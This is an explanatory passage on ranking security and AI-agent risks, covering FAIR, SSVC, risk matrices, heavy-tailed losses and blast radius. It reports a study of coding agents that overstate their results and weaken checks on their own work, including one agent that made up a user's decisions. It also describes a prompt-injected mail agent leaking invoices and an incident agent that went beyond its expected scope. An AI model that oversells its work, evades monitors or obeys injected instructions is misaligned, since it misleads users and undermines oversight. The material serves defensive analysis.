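A team can avoid some of that difficulty by examining what agents have done in real work. In 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI systems behave, did this for coding agents, which write and change software for a developer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers about 8,600 sessions, just over half from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest from Transluce's own staff.

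The researchers looked for two behaviours. In what they called overselling, an agent leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better checked than the record supports. In monitor evasion, an agent weakens the checks on its own work without the user's permission.

They wrote detailed instructions for recognising each behaviour and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, apply them to every session. While drafting the instructions, they tested them on 100 random sessions, compared the results with a small set labelled by people, and had another model argue against each case marked severe.

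| | Sessions judged | Behaviour present | Judged severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling, public sessions | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Overselling, Transluce's sessions | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, public sessions | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce's sessions | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The judge marked a case severe if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product, an irreversible change, or a leak of private data. It also marked a case severe for flagrant conduct, such as knowingly reporting success after a failure. The judge excluded honest mistakes and had to answer "not severe" when the record was inconclusive.

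A session can therefore count as severe without doing much harm. One agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned feature, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and recorded them as decisions. The user noticed, and the record was undone with little harm, but the case still counted as severe. The 1.9% is the rate of alarming sessions, and the rate of damaging ones is probably lower.

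The same result can look common or rare depending on the unit, so a vendor and a critic could each quote a correct figure that suits their case. *SWE-chat* describes 6,000 sessions with 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 calls per session. Severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions is about one case in 53 sessions or, at that average, one in 3,000 tool calls.

Monitor evasion was about 20 times as common in the public sessions as in Transluce's. The groups differed in their users and their work, and many sessions had no review process for an agent to weaken, so the study doesn't establish which difference caused the gap. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion cases in the public data (41) came from one user's sessions, perhaps because that user had written unusually explicit review rules. Writing more rules creates more possible violations, so a careful user can have more recorded violations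 than a careless one.

These clusters make the rates less certain, because nearly 5,000 sessions from a few users carry less information than the same number from 5,000 users. The researchers also warn against comparing models, because developers used different models for different tasks.

The judge probably missed some cases and wrongly counted others. It had only the session record, so it missed harm that appeared later, and the researchers found it hard to detect when an agent left something out. But some users seemed content for the agent to skip a check, and the judge may have counted their sessions anyway.

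A company using these results has to decide which group it resembles. If its developers run 1,000 sessions a day, the public rate implies 19 severe cases of monitor evasion a day. Transluce's rate rounds to zero, but even a clean record over 3,671 sessions would be consistent with a rate of about 0.08%, or about four severe cases in a five-day week. The company would do better to measure a sample of its own sessions.

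### Why past counts mislead

Every method described so far uses past events to predict future ones, but attackers change what they do. According to Empirical Security, even EPSS version 3 lost a little accuracy over two years as its training data aged. Fixing the flaws attackers favoured last year also gives them a reason to try others.

A count can also rise because measurement improves. Sensors recorded attempts to exploit almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, and by 2025 the EPSS developers were seeing about 12,000 a month. Part of that rise came from new data sources added in version 4, including records of malicious software. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, which compares versions 3 and 4, explains that the meaning of a given EPSS score also changed. A company that kept its old threshold would have ended up with a different list of flaws to fix.

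AI may change frequencies more than any of this, because it makes repeated attempts easy. Human attackers have limited time, so they skip old or obscure flaws that probably aren't worth the effort. If each try has a 0.1% chance of working, someone who gives up after 20 tries succeeds about 2% of the time. A program that makes 5,000 independent tries succeeds more than 99% of the time, even though each try is no more likely to work.

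Outpost24's *Agentic AI Security Risks* collects examples from 2026. During a security test in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into one. The security company Sysdig described what it believes is the first ransomware attack that a language model carried out from start to finish. The attack began with a known flaw that the victim hadn't patched. When one step failed, the agent sent a corrected version 31 seconds later.

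Outpost24 sells tools for finding exposed systems, so it has a reason to stress this danger, and two of its examples come from tests that went wrong. But its argument doesn't depend on those examples. Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts were already aimed at flaws more than ten years old. If trying a flaw takes almost no effort, one that nobody has attacked for years may be safe only because nobody has tried. A forecast trained on the choices of human attackers would underestimate its chance of being attacked until the data included enough new attacks. The KEV catalogue showed no rise by late July 2026, which is some evidence against a sudden surge, but the catalogue covers few flaws and lags behind events.

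Counts of agent incidents are also less reliable because companies disclose incidents late and leave things out. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of public incidents in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator didn't intend. By 30 October 2026 the ledger had 59 incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

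Because of this delay, the most recent months always appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. An incident that began on 21 August had only about an even chance of being public by 30 October, and a later one had less. The real delay is probably longer, because the ledger can't include incidents that companies haven't yet disclosed or never will. A drop in recorded incidents from June to September therefore doesn't show that agents are getting safer.

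The disclosures also leave out much of what a forecaster would need. Only 24% fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Without these details, another company can't tell whether its own agent could fail in the same way or whether it is running the model that failed.

The ledger doesn't record how many agent sessions took place over those 15 months, so the 59 incidents don't give a rate per session. A company that logs its own agents' sessions and failures can calculate its own.

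## Combining severity and frequency into a ranking

Insurers have to set a price before they know how many claims will arrive or how large each one will be. They treat a year's loss as the sum of a random number of random amounts. If N is the number of incidents in a year, and X₁, X₂ and so on are their costs, the year's loss is

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, apply this model to cyber incidents. The usual version assumes that the number of incidents has no bearing on what each one costs. The average yearly loss is then the average number of incidents multiplied by the average cost of one:

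E[Z] = E[N] × E[X]

A finding's expected loss is the number of incidents it causes per year multiplied by the average loss per incident. A finding that leads to four incidents a year at an average of $5,000 each has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. Because every finding is measured in the same unit, a team can compare frequent minor incidents with rare severe ones.

Expected loss doesn't show how much one year can differ from the next. The variance does:

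Var(Z) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × (E[X])²

The Var(X) term accounts for differences in cost between incidents, and the Var(N) term accounts for differences in the number of incidents between years. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to read because it is in dollars.

### Two problems that cost $100,000 a year

Suppose a company loses $2,000 to refund fraud 50 times a year. It also expects a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock its files and demand payment, to cost it $10 million once every 100 years. Each risk has an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

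To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every incident costs exactly the stated amount, so Var(X) is zero, and that incidents arrive independently at a steady rate. The yearly count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The standard deviations are:

- refund fraud: √50 × $2,000, or about $14,000
- ransomware: √0.01 × $10,000,000, or $1,000,000

In about 95 years out of 100, refund fraud will cost between $72,000 and $128,000. The company can budget for that and use the average loss of $100,000 to decide which controls to buy. A $30,000 control that halves the fraud saves an average of $50,000 a year, so it is worth buying.

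Ransomware will cost the company nothing in 99 years out of 100. But if the company has only $3 million in reserve, one attack will put it out of business, and the chance of at least one attack in the next ten years is nearly 10%. The company might sensibly pay more than $100,000 a year to prevent an attack, although on average it would spend more than it saved.

Insurance is one way to do that. An insurer that covers 1,000 such companies should expect ten attacks a year, costing $100 million, with a standard deviation of about $32 million. That works out to $100,000 per company, give or take $32,000. This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent. If all 1,000 companies use the same software supplier and criminals break into it, the insurer could owe $10 billion in one year.

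Average loss is a good basis for ranking risks when a company could pay for the worst plausible outcome and has enough incidents for good and bad luck to even out. When a single incident could close the company, the ranking should be based on the rare, very large losses (the tail).

A manager concerned about rare, large losses can ask what loss would be exceeded only one year in ten. A risk analysis standard from The Open Group, an industry consortium, lists this figure, along with the average, as a useful way to summarise results. For refund fraud it is about $118,000. For ransomware it is zero, even at one year in 100, because the yearly chance of an attack is just under 1%. The threshold has to be rarer than the rarest event the manager cares about.

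### How heavy the tail is

Real incidents vary widely in cost. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found that 85% of recorded events cost less than $2 million, but 5% cost more than $10 million, 1.4% more than $100 million and 0.17% more than $1 billion. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) used records from Advisen, a company that collects public reports of cyber incidents, and found that data breaches between 2008 and 2021 cost $11.4 million on average, 60 times the median of $190,000.

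Like the shop's three findings, real types of incident can rank differently depending on whether a team uses average or median cost. In an earlier version of the same records, Malavasi and colleagues found that physically lost or stolen data cost more on average than errors in setting up IT systems, at $24.6 million compared with $18.8 million. The order reverses by median cost, which was $240,000 for lost or stolen data and $820,000 for set-up errors.

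A power law is a common model for such losses. The chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss and α is the tail index. A smaller α means very large losses are more common. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports α estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, against about 0.9 for one French insurer's marine losses and about 1 for some Belgian fire losses.

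If α is 0.65, losses ten times as large are only about 4.5 times as rare. Losses between $10 million and $100 million therefore add more to the total than losses between $1 million and $10 million, and losses between $100 million and $1 billion add even more. The average keeps growing as larger losses occur, and the expected loss is infinite for any α of 1 or less.

In practice, losses have an upper limit, and the average depends on that limit. The table assumes a minimum loss of $10,000 and an α of 0.65, and counts any loss above the limit as equal to the limit.

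| Largest possible loss | Median loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $29,000 | $125,000 |
| $100 million | $29,000 | $700,000 |
| $10 billion | $29,000 | $3.6 million |

Two analysts who agree about every ordinary incident could differ by a factor of 29 on expected loss because they set different limits on the largest possible loss. A small company can choose this limit fairly easily, since it can't lose much more than it is worth.

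The evidence for such a heavy tail is good but not conclusive. Malavasi and colleagues estimated tail indices below 0.5 for most incident types, which implies an even heavier tail. But of the 132,126 events in their data, only 3,792 had both a recorded loss and the company details they needed. Companies avoid reporting incidents, and if large losses are harder to hide than small ones, the records exaggerate the tail. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* also fits the losses with a lognormal curve, which has a long tail but a finite average.

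A test on different data gave a similar result. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, combined insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 with a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, each costing at least $1 billion. They found a power law plausible, with events ten times as large five to seven times as rare, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.7 to 0.85. They had to estimate many of the losses from the number of victims.

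A company's own records are a poor guide to its rare, very large losses. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, 1.4% of incidents cost more than $100 million. At that rate, a company with 20 recorded incidents would have a 75% chance of never having had a loss that large. Records from other companies help only if those companies are similar. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that 0.7% of insurance claims from firms with revenue under $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger firms. Losses also depend on the type of incident. The cyber insurer Resilience says in *Using quantified risk to prioritize vulnerability remediation beyond basic patching* that ransomware accounted for 12% of its manufacturing claims but 90% of the losses. A manufacturer that ranked problems by how often they led to a claim would rank ransomware far too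 low.

### Risk matrices

Most organisations that rank risks use a risk matrix rather than calculating any of this. A risk matrix is a grid of frequency bands against severity bands, in which each cell has a rating or a colour. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, notes that Norwegian oil industry standards recommend matrices for most of their illustrations of risk analysis.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that matrices often rank risks wrongly. A three-by-three matrix might divide each scale into equal thirds, with frequency running from a 0% to a 100% chance in a year and severity from $0 to $10 million.

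| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frequency | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium frequency | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low frequency | Green | Green | Green |

A company uses a risk matrix to rank two risks. Payroll fraud has a 34% chance and would cost $3.4 million, so it is rated medium frequency and medium severity, which is yellow. A warehouse shutdown has a 32% chance and would cost $6.6 million, so it is rated low frequency and medium severity, which is green. The matrix ranks payroll fraud higher, even though its expected loss is $1.16 million and the shutdown's is $2.11 million.

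Moving the cuts doesn't solve this. Risks with the same expected loss (frequency × severity) lie on a curve, but the cells have straight borders, so each cell's range of expected losses overlaps with its neighbours' ranges. For example, the medium-medium cell covers $1.11 million to $4.44 million, and the green cell below it covers zero to $2.22 million.

The colours in the table follow rules that Cox proposed. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on a management blog, explains them. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. A small increase in frequency and severity should never move a risk straight from green to red. As far as possible, equal risks should have the same colour. With three colours, the table above is the only three-by-three matrix that obeys all the rules.

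In that matrix, anything in the lowest frequency band is green, however much harm it would do. The ransomware attack with a 1% yearly chance of costing $10 million is green, and so is a 32% chance of losing the same amount. A company that could not survive such a loss may reasonably want that cell to be red. Cox's rules forbid this because they are based on expected loss, which is the wrong measure of risk for that company.

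Risk matrices perform worst when frequent problems tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common in security. For example, a four-cell matrix might split each scale in half and rate a risk Low if it falls in the lower half of both scales and Medium if it falls in the lower half of only one. If every risk's severity and frequency, as fractions of their scales, add up to 0.75, a risk at (0.4, 0.35) is Low and has a product of 0.14, while one at (0.7, 0.05) is Medium and has a product of 0.035. The Low risks all have products above 0.125 and the Medium risks all have products of 0.125 or less, so the matrix gets every comparison between a Low and a Medium risk backwards. Random guessing would get half of them right, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for some sets of risks.

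Matrices also can't rank risks within the same cell. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

Some organisations try to get a finer ranking by numbering the bands from 1 to 5 and multiplying the numbers. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that the numbers only give the order of the bands, like places in a race. They don't show how far apart the bands are, so multiplying them is meaningless. For example, a risk with very low frequency and very high severity scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a risk that is medium on both scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the medium risk looks nearly twice as large. Krisper also lists a scale of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 for the same five bands, and on that scale both risks score 16, even though the risks themselves haven't changed.

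Krisper repeats an example from Cox and others in which a US military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, and the ten-pound leak gets the higher severity rating, so it ranks higher overall. But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

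Adding the severity and frequency numbers makes sense if each band covers values ten times as large as the band below, because the sum then tracks the order of magnitude of the expected loss. A finding whose sum is at least two points higher than another's always has the larger expected loss, but one whose sum is only one point higher may not.

Defenders of matrices mostly say that ranking isn't a matrix's main use. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, says that matrices prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating, present complicated information concisely, and give some consistency. Glen Alleman, who described his work on a crewed spaceflight program in a comment on Eight to Late, said that his team defines each of the five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms and doesn't multiply anything. These definitions remove much of the vagueness.

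These are good reasons to draw a matrix in a meeting, but Cox's main point still applies. A team that spends its budget from the top of a matrix down will sometimes fix a smaller risk before a larger one. A matrix can reasonably separate obviously serious findings from obviously trivial ones, but a team should compare findings near the borders by some other method.

### Estimating in dollars with FAIR

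Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) uses quantities instead of bands. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss" and divides it into those two factors.

Loss event frequency is how often a loss happens. Without a direct record of losses, an analyst can estimate it from the number of attempts and their success rate. FAIR calls the success rate "vulnerability", which here does not mean a software flaw. The number of attempts depends on how often attackers come across the target and how often they then decide to act. For a published software flaw, an EPSS score can help estimate the number of attempts.

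Loss magnitude is what one event costs. Some of the cost is direct, such as lost working time or the price of replacing equipment. The rest comes from other people's reactions, such as lawsuits, fines and customers who leave. FAIR counts these reactions separately because they don't always happen.

The small firm's mail agent can go through FAIR as follows:

1. The loss scenario is the hidden instruction that makes the agent forward the firm's invoices.
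2. The earlier estimate of 100 hostile messages a year, of which the agent obeys 1%, gives a loss event frequency of one a year.
3. After each leak the firm pays a consultant $3,000 to find out what got out.
4. After one leak in ten, a fraudster uses a stolen invoice to trick a customer, and the firm pays $50,000 in compensation. That adds $5,000 per leak on average.
5. The loss magnitude averages $8,000, and the expected loss is $8,000 a year.

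The figures of 100 messages and 1% are uncertain, so FAIR uses ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the owner is 90% sure that the number of hostile messages is between 30 and 300, and 90% sure that the agent obeys between 0.3% and 3% of them. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a random value from each range, multiplies the two, and repeats this thousands of times.

If both estimates follow a lognormal curve, the result is between 0.2 and 4.6 leaks a year, with 90% confidence. Multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together would have given 0.09 to 9, which is too wide because both estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. The average is about 1.5 leaks a year instead of one, because the high values raise it more than the low ones lower it, and this raises the expected loss to about $12,000.

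A team can't run a FAIR analysis on every finding, because each type of attacker and asset needs its own scenario and someone has to defend every estimate. FAIR suits a few dozen large decisions better than the thousands of software flaws that a scanner reports.

### SSVC: a decision without a score

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to prioritize thousands of flaws. It replaces a numerical score with a decision tree. It is "stakeholder-specific" because the people who handle flaws have different jobs, and a single ranking doesn't suit them all.

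CISA (2022) published a version for US government bodies and critical infrastructure that anyone may use. An analyst answers four questions:

- Exploitation: has anyone used the flaw in an attack, has someone published a way to do it, or neither?
- Automatable: could an attacker reliably automate every step from finding targets to breaking in?
- Technical impact: would the attacker get partial or total control of the affected component?
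- Mission and well-being: how much do essential services or people's welfare depend on the component (low, medium or high)?

Each of the 36 combinations of answers leads to one of four decisions. Track means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle. Track* means the same, with closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual. Act means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

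Heartbleed shows how the tree works. Attackers were using it, so exploitation is active. They needed no account and no help from a victim, so a program could carry out the whole attack, which makes the flaw automatable. The technical impact is arguable because the flaw leaked only small pieces of memory, which suggests "partial", but CISA says to answer "total" if the leak includes credentials that give complete control of the system. The decision then depends on what the server is used for.

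| Mission and well-being | Partial impact | Total impact |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Attend | Attend |
| Medium | Attend | Act |
| High | Act | Act |

All six outcomes call for a faster fix than usual, although Heartbleed's original CVSS rating was only Medium. The difference comes mainly from the question about exploitation. If someone had published a way to exploit Heartbleed but nobody had used it, the outcome for a low-importance server would have been Track.

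SSVC avoids multiplying labels because people decided the outcome for each combination directly. A hospital that disagrees with one of the 36 decisions can rewrite that row and explain why, which is much harder to do with a formula.

But the tree, like the matrix, only sorts findings into bands. If 40 findings come out as Act, SSVC doesn't rank them. It also has no "unknown" answer, so analysts have to choose the most reasonable assumption. In CISA's version, no flaw can reach Act until attackers have used it. That is sensible when most flaws are never attacked, but it means a flaw can't be rated Act in time to protect its first victims. How hard a flaw is to fix also doesn't affect the decision.

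### Ranking by what an hour of work removes

Suppose a security team has 50 hours to spend and three findings:

| Finding | Expected loss a year | Share the fix removes | Hours | Saving | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | 20% | 40 | $20,000 | $500 |
| B | $40,000 | 90% | 12 | $36,000 | $3,000 |
| C | $60,000 | 50% | 80 | $30,000 | $375 |

If the team ranks by expected loss, it starts with A, saves $20,000 a year, and has ten hours left, which isn't enough for either of the others. If it ranks by saving per hour, it starts with B and saves $36,000, with 38 hours left over. A is the largest risk, but the team can do little to reduce it.

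Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, compared ways of prioritizing simulated risks. Funding the largest risks first sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same budget. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets. He used simple random risks and fixes that didn't affect one another, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a real company.

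Small budgets are an exception because each fix has to be completed in full. Suppose the team has only 40 hours and must choose between A and a one-hour fix that saves $5,000. The one-hour fix saves ten times as much per hour, but doing it first leaves 39 hours, and A needs 40. The team should compare the few combinations that fit its budget, which takes minutes, and ask for a little more time where that would help. With 52 hours instead of 50, it could have done both A and B and saved $56,000.

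Fixes can also overlap. If the firm removes its mail agent's permission to send, a filter for hidden instructions saves much less than before, so the team should recalculate the list after each fix. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, adds that a priority list is the wrong tool when the benefits of fixes are uncertain and the fixes tend to succeed or fail together. If the top two fixes both rely on the same vendor's filter, one fault in the filter defeats both. A company worried about rare, very large losses may do better with the top fix and a slightly worse one that works differently.

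### Guesses, adaptive attackers and events with no history

The inputs to these calculations are often guesses, which is the most common objection to using them. But a team that refuses to estimate still has to choose what to fix, and the guesses behind that choice are harder to check. The Open Group recommends less precise estimates, because a range that probably contains the true value is more useful than an exact figure that is probably wrong.

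Its standard includes a test to help people set such ranges. The analyst imagines two ways to win $1,000. One pays if the true value falls inside their range, and the other pays if they spin a wheel and win, which has a 90% chance of happening. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% sure of their range and should widen it.

It also helps to work out how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. With 50 hours, fixing B beats fixing A as long as B's expected loss is more than about $22,000. The estimate was $40,000, so it could be almost twice the true figure without changing the choice. If the threshold had been $39,000, the team would need better data or should admit that the two are about equal. This check matters more when losses are heavy-tailed, because the estimated average can be off by much more than a factor of two.

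Attackers also respond to defences. The Open Group models this by letting the chance that an attacker acts depend on how valuable the target looks, how much effort the attack would take and how likely the attacker is to get caught. Encrypting a database may therefore reduce both the number of attacks and the chance that each one succeeds. But some attackers will switch to another method. If the small firm secures its mail agent, a fraudster may telephone the bookkeeper instead, and the firm will save less than it estimated. Nobody can calculate that effect precisely, so a team should re-estimate related risks after a major fix.

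Rates also change for reasons unrelated to one company's defences. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* found that an organisation's yearly chance of a cyber incident had almost quadrupled since 2008, and that the median loss had risen from $190,000 to nearly $3 million. An expected loss based on 2010 records would be far too low today.

The objection is strongest for events that have never happened, because they have no observed frequency. A company that has gone 20 years without a certain disaster can conclude only that the disaster happens less than about once in seven years, by the same arithmetic as for test runs without a failure.

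One option is to estimate the likelihood of the steps that would lead to the event, since some of those steps will have happened before. Another is to ask experts for scenarios and their likelihoods, which banks have long done for rare losses, according to Malavasi and colleagues. A third is to extend the curve of known losses. Henderson and colleagues did this, estimating that an event 100 times as large as the biggest of 2020–2024 would happen about every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. The estimate is useful, but it assumes that such an event would follow the same pattern as smaller ones, which nobody can check.

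When the frequency is this uncertain, a company can often do more about the severity. The small firm, for example, could remove its mail agent's permission to send email.

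## Blast radius: how far the damage can spread

The blast radius of a component, such as a laptop, password, server or agent, is everything that could be harmed if an attacker took over that component or it misbehaved. Taking away the mail agent's permission to send would shrink its blast radius by limiting what a successful hostile message could do, but it wouldn't make such messages rarer or the agent less likely to obey one. Once the owner has connected the bank account, the mail agent's blast radius includes the firm's money as well as its invoices.

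The definition assumes the failure has happened and doesn't cover how likely it was. It also needs a rule for where to stop counting damage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stops where a new authorisation decision is needed. For example, if the bank phones the owner before every payment, the balance is outside the agent's blast radius, as long as the owner checks each payment before approving it.

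### From explosives to accounts

The blast radius of an explosive is the distance within which it does damage. In a computer system, damage spreads through shared passwords, permissions and software, so physical distance matters much less. A break-in may reach a server on another continent without affecting the next one in the rack.

Engineers who run large online services use "blast radius" for accidents as well as attacks. In chaos engineering, a team deliberately breaks part of a live system, for example by switching off a server, to see whether the rest can cope. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of the method last updated in March 2019, includes "Minimize Blast Radius" and makes the engineer responsible for containing the fallout from a test. *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter in O'Reilly's book *Chaos Engineering*, opens with the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which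 began as a test of a backup power source for the coolant pumps. The chapter also reports that some of its writers' own tests, meant for a small percentage of users, spread to more users and needed an emergency stop.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, recommends building a service as several separate copies, or cells, each serving some of the customers. Its guide *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) calls the extent of the damage "scope of impact". The guide's section *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to a ship's bulkheads, which keep a hole in the hull from flooding every compartment.

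Google makes the same comparison with ships in its advice on resisting attacks. It separates its systems by role, location and time. If two programs run under the same role, an intruder who takes over one can read everything the other can. Google therefore suggests giving a program that handles photos and one that handles text chats different roles, even if one team runs both.

The idea appeared by 2009, under another name, in identity security, which protects accounts and credentials. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) described an "identity snowball attack", in which an intruder takes over one computer, uses the accounts logged in there to take over others, and repeats this from each of them. Microsoft now lists "Minimize blast radius and segment access" under "assume breach", a principle of its zero trust security strategy that means designing a system as if an intruder were already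 inside it.

Blast-RADIUS, which researchers announced in July 2024, is a flaw in RADIUS, an old protocol that networks use to check logins. It lets an attacker between the network equipment and the login server forge an approval. Despite its name, the flaw is unrelated to the blast radius discussed here.

### Ways in, rights on paper and actual damage

Suppose a company's AI agent answers customers' emails. The agent has a token that can read 50,000 customer records in a support database. It also has a token for the build system, which turns programmers' code into the live product, because somebody wanted the agent to publish corrections to the help pages. The second token can deploy code to production, the servers that customers use. A database there holds the records of 2 million other customers.

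| Term | Question it answers | For this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | How could an attacker get in? | Any email that the agent reads |
| Privilege | What rights does the agent have on paper? | Read the support database, deploy through the build system |
| Blast radius | What could come to harm if the agent failed? | 2.05 million records and the live product |
| Severity | How much harm would one failure do? | The cost of losing or exposing those things |
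| Actual damage | What did one particular incident do? | For example, an intruder copied 300 records before somebody noticed |

A component can have a small attack surface and a large blast radius. A master key kept offline in a safe is hard to steal, but a thief who got it could open everything. A public website that shows only brochures is the opposite, because anyone can reach it but an intruder gains little.

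Listed privileges are a poor guide to blast radius. The build token's listed rights include deployment but not access to customer records. Past incidents can mislead too. If the intruder copied only 300 records, the agent may not have been able to reach more, or someone may have noticed quickly.

### Following the paths

The usual way to work out a blast radius is to draw a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an identity, a credential, a system or a store of data. An arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can control or read B. The calculation starts at the component that has failed and follows every arrow until there is nothing new to reach:

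1. The agent holds the support token and the build token.
2. The support token opens the support database, which has 50,000 records.
3. The build token can put new code on the production server.
4. The production server holds the password to the main database, because it needs the data to serve customers. Any code that runs there can therefore read another 2 million records.

The agent's own tokens give it a direct reach of 50,000 records, but its full reach is 2.05 million, 41 times as many. Removing the deploy right deletes the arrow from the build token to the production server and brings the full reach back to 50,000. This requires no change to the agent's model, the main database or its password.

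Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, write the calculation as a sum. If Reach(x) is everything that the arrows lead to from component x, and w(v) is the weight of each thing v, the blast radius is

BR(x) = the sum of w(v) over every v in Reach(x)

Here the weight is the number of records. A database counts once, even if the agent can get to it by three routes.

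Removing an arrow only helps if no other route leads to the same place. Perhaps the agent can also read the build system's logs, and a programmer once printed the main database's password in one of them. If the agent can connect to that database, its full reach is still 2.05 million after it loses the deploy right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly warns that an agent that can't delete a backup directly may still be able to get it deleted indirectly. It adds that a list of the tools in an agent's prompt will miss rights that the agent gets from its environment.

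Dunagan and colleagues did this calculation for a real organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. Their graph had arrows for logins, group memberships and administrator rights. In their small example, Alice is logged in to her desktop computer and belongs to a project group that administers a test computer. An intruder on the desktop can act as Alice, use the group's rights and take over the test computer. Removing Alice from the group eliminates that route.

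The Heat-ray paper describes an organisation in which an attacker who took over almost any machine could go on to take over many others. It attributes this to access rights that had built up over time, each of which had seemed reasonable when somebody granted it. The Heat-ray tool looks for a small set of changes that would cut many attack routes at once, shows them to an administrator, and learns from which ones the administrator accepts. After a few hours of an administrator's time, the changes it found would cut the number of machines that could launch a large-scale attack by 96%. That figure comes from one organisation's graph and not from staged attacks, so it is strong evidence that a few connections can matter a great deal but weaker evidence about how much another company would gain.

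The login arrows came from logins observed over a short period, such as a week, so a desktop's blast radius can grow in an afternoon if an administrator with broad access logs in to fix the printer, even if no permissions change.

A simple graph can miss harm that requires two rights together. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives the example of an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send email outside the company. Each right is acceptable alone, but together they let the agent leak the documents. The graph would show that the agent can reach both the documents and the email system, but it wouldn't show the leak. A team has to list dangerous combinations separately.

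The graph can also overstate the average damage, because every arrow in it is assumed to work. If a person reviews each deployment and catches nine out of ten malicious ones, the agent's worst case is still 2.05 million records, but the average is 250,000 (50,000 + 0.1 × 2,000,000).

Blast radius also has no agreed unit. Conference slides published by USENIX (2024), a computing association, define it for each service by the tenants (customers) and resources involved. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) instead measures how far apart an agent's possible actions are. One agent in its worked example has a direct radius of 0.055 and an effective radius of 0.219, which can't be compared with a number of records. Anyone quoting a blast radius should therefore give its unit and the component it starts from.

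### Scope times severity

Security chiefs who have to approve agents rarely have time to draw a graph for each one. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, offers four questions to ask instead:

- What content does the agent read that an attacker could have written or altered?
- What can it do, and on whose behalf?
- What is the blast radius if it acts against its owner's intentions?
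- Can security staff see what it does and tell its actions from a person's?

For the blast radius, he writes that "Scope X severity is the quick calculation". Scope runs from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an anomaly through an annoyance and a data exposure to a true incident. He doesn't attach numbers to either, so the multiplication serves as a reminder to consider both. An agent that could expose one confidential file and an agent that could misplace every file in the company may both need attention, the first because of severity and the second because of scope.

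The calculation leaves out frequency. The question about untrusted content partly covers it, because an agent is hard to hijack if it reads nothing an attacker could have written. Clinton goes further and says the risk specific to agents is then "near zero", but his own example gives some reason to doubt this.

Anthropic had an agent that helped respond to incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents, and Clinton's team judged that it read no untrusted content. The worst outcome they could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. In November 2025 they moved the agent to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, before any human had arrived, the agent messaged another agent that could write code and asked it for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

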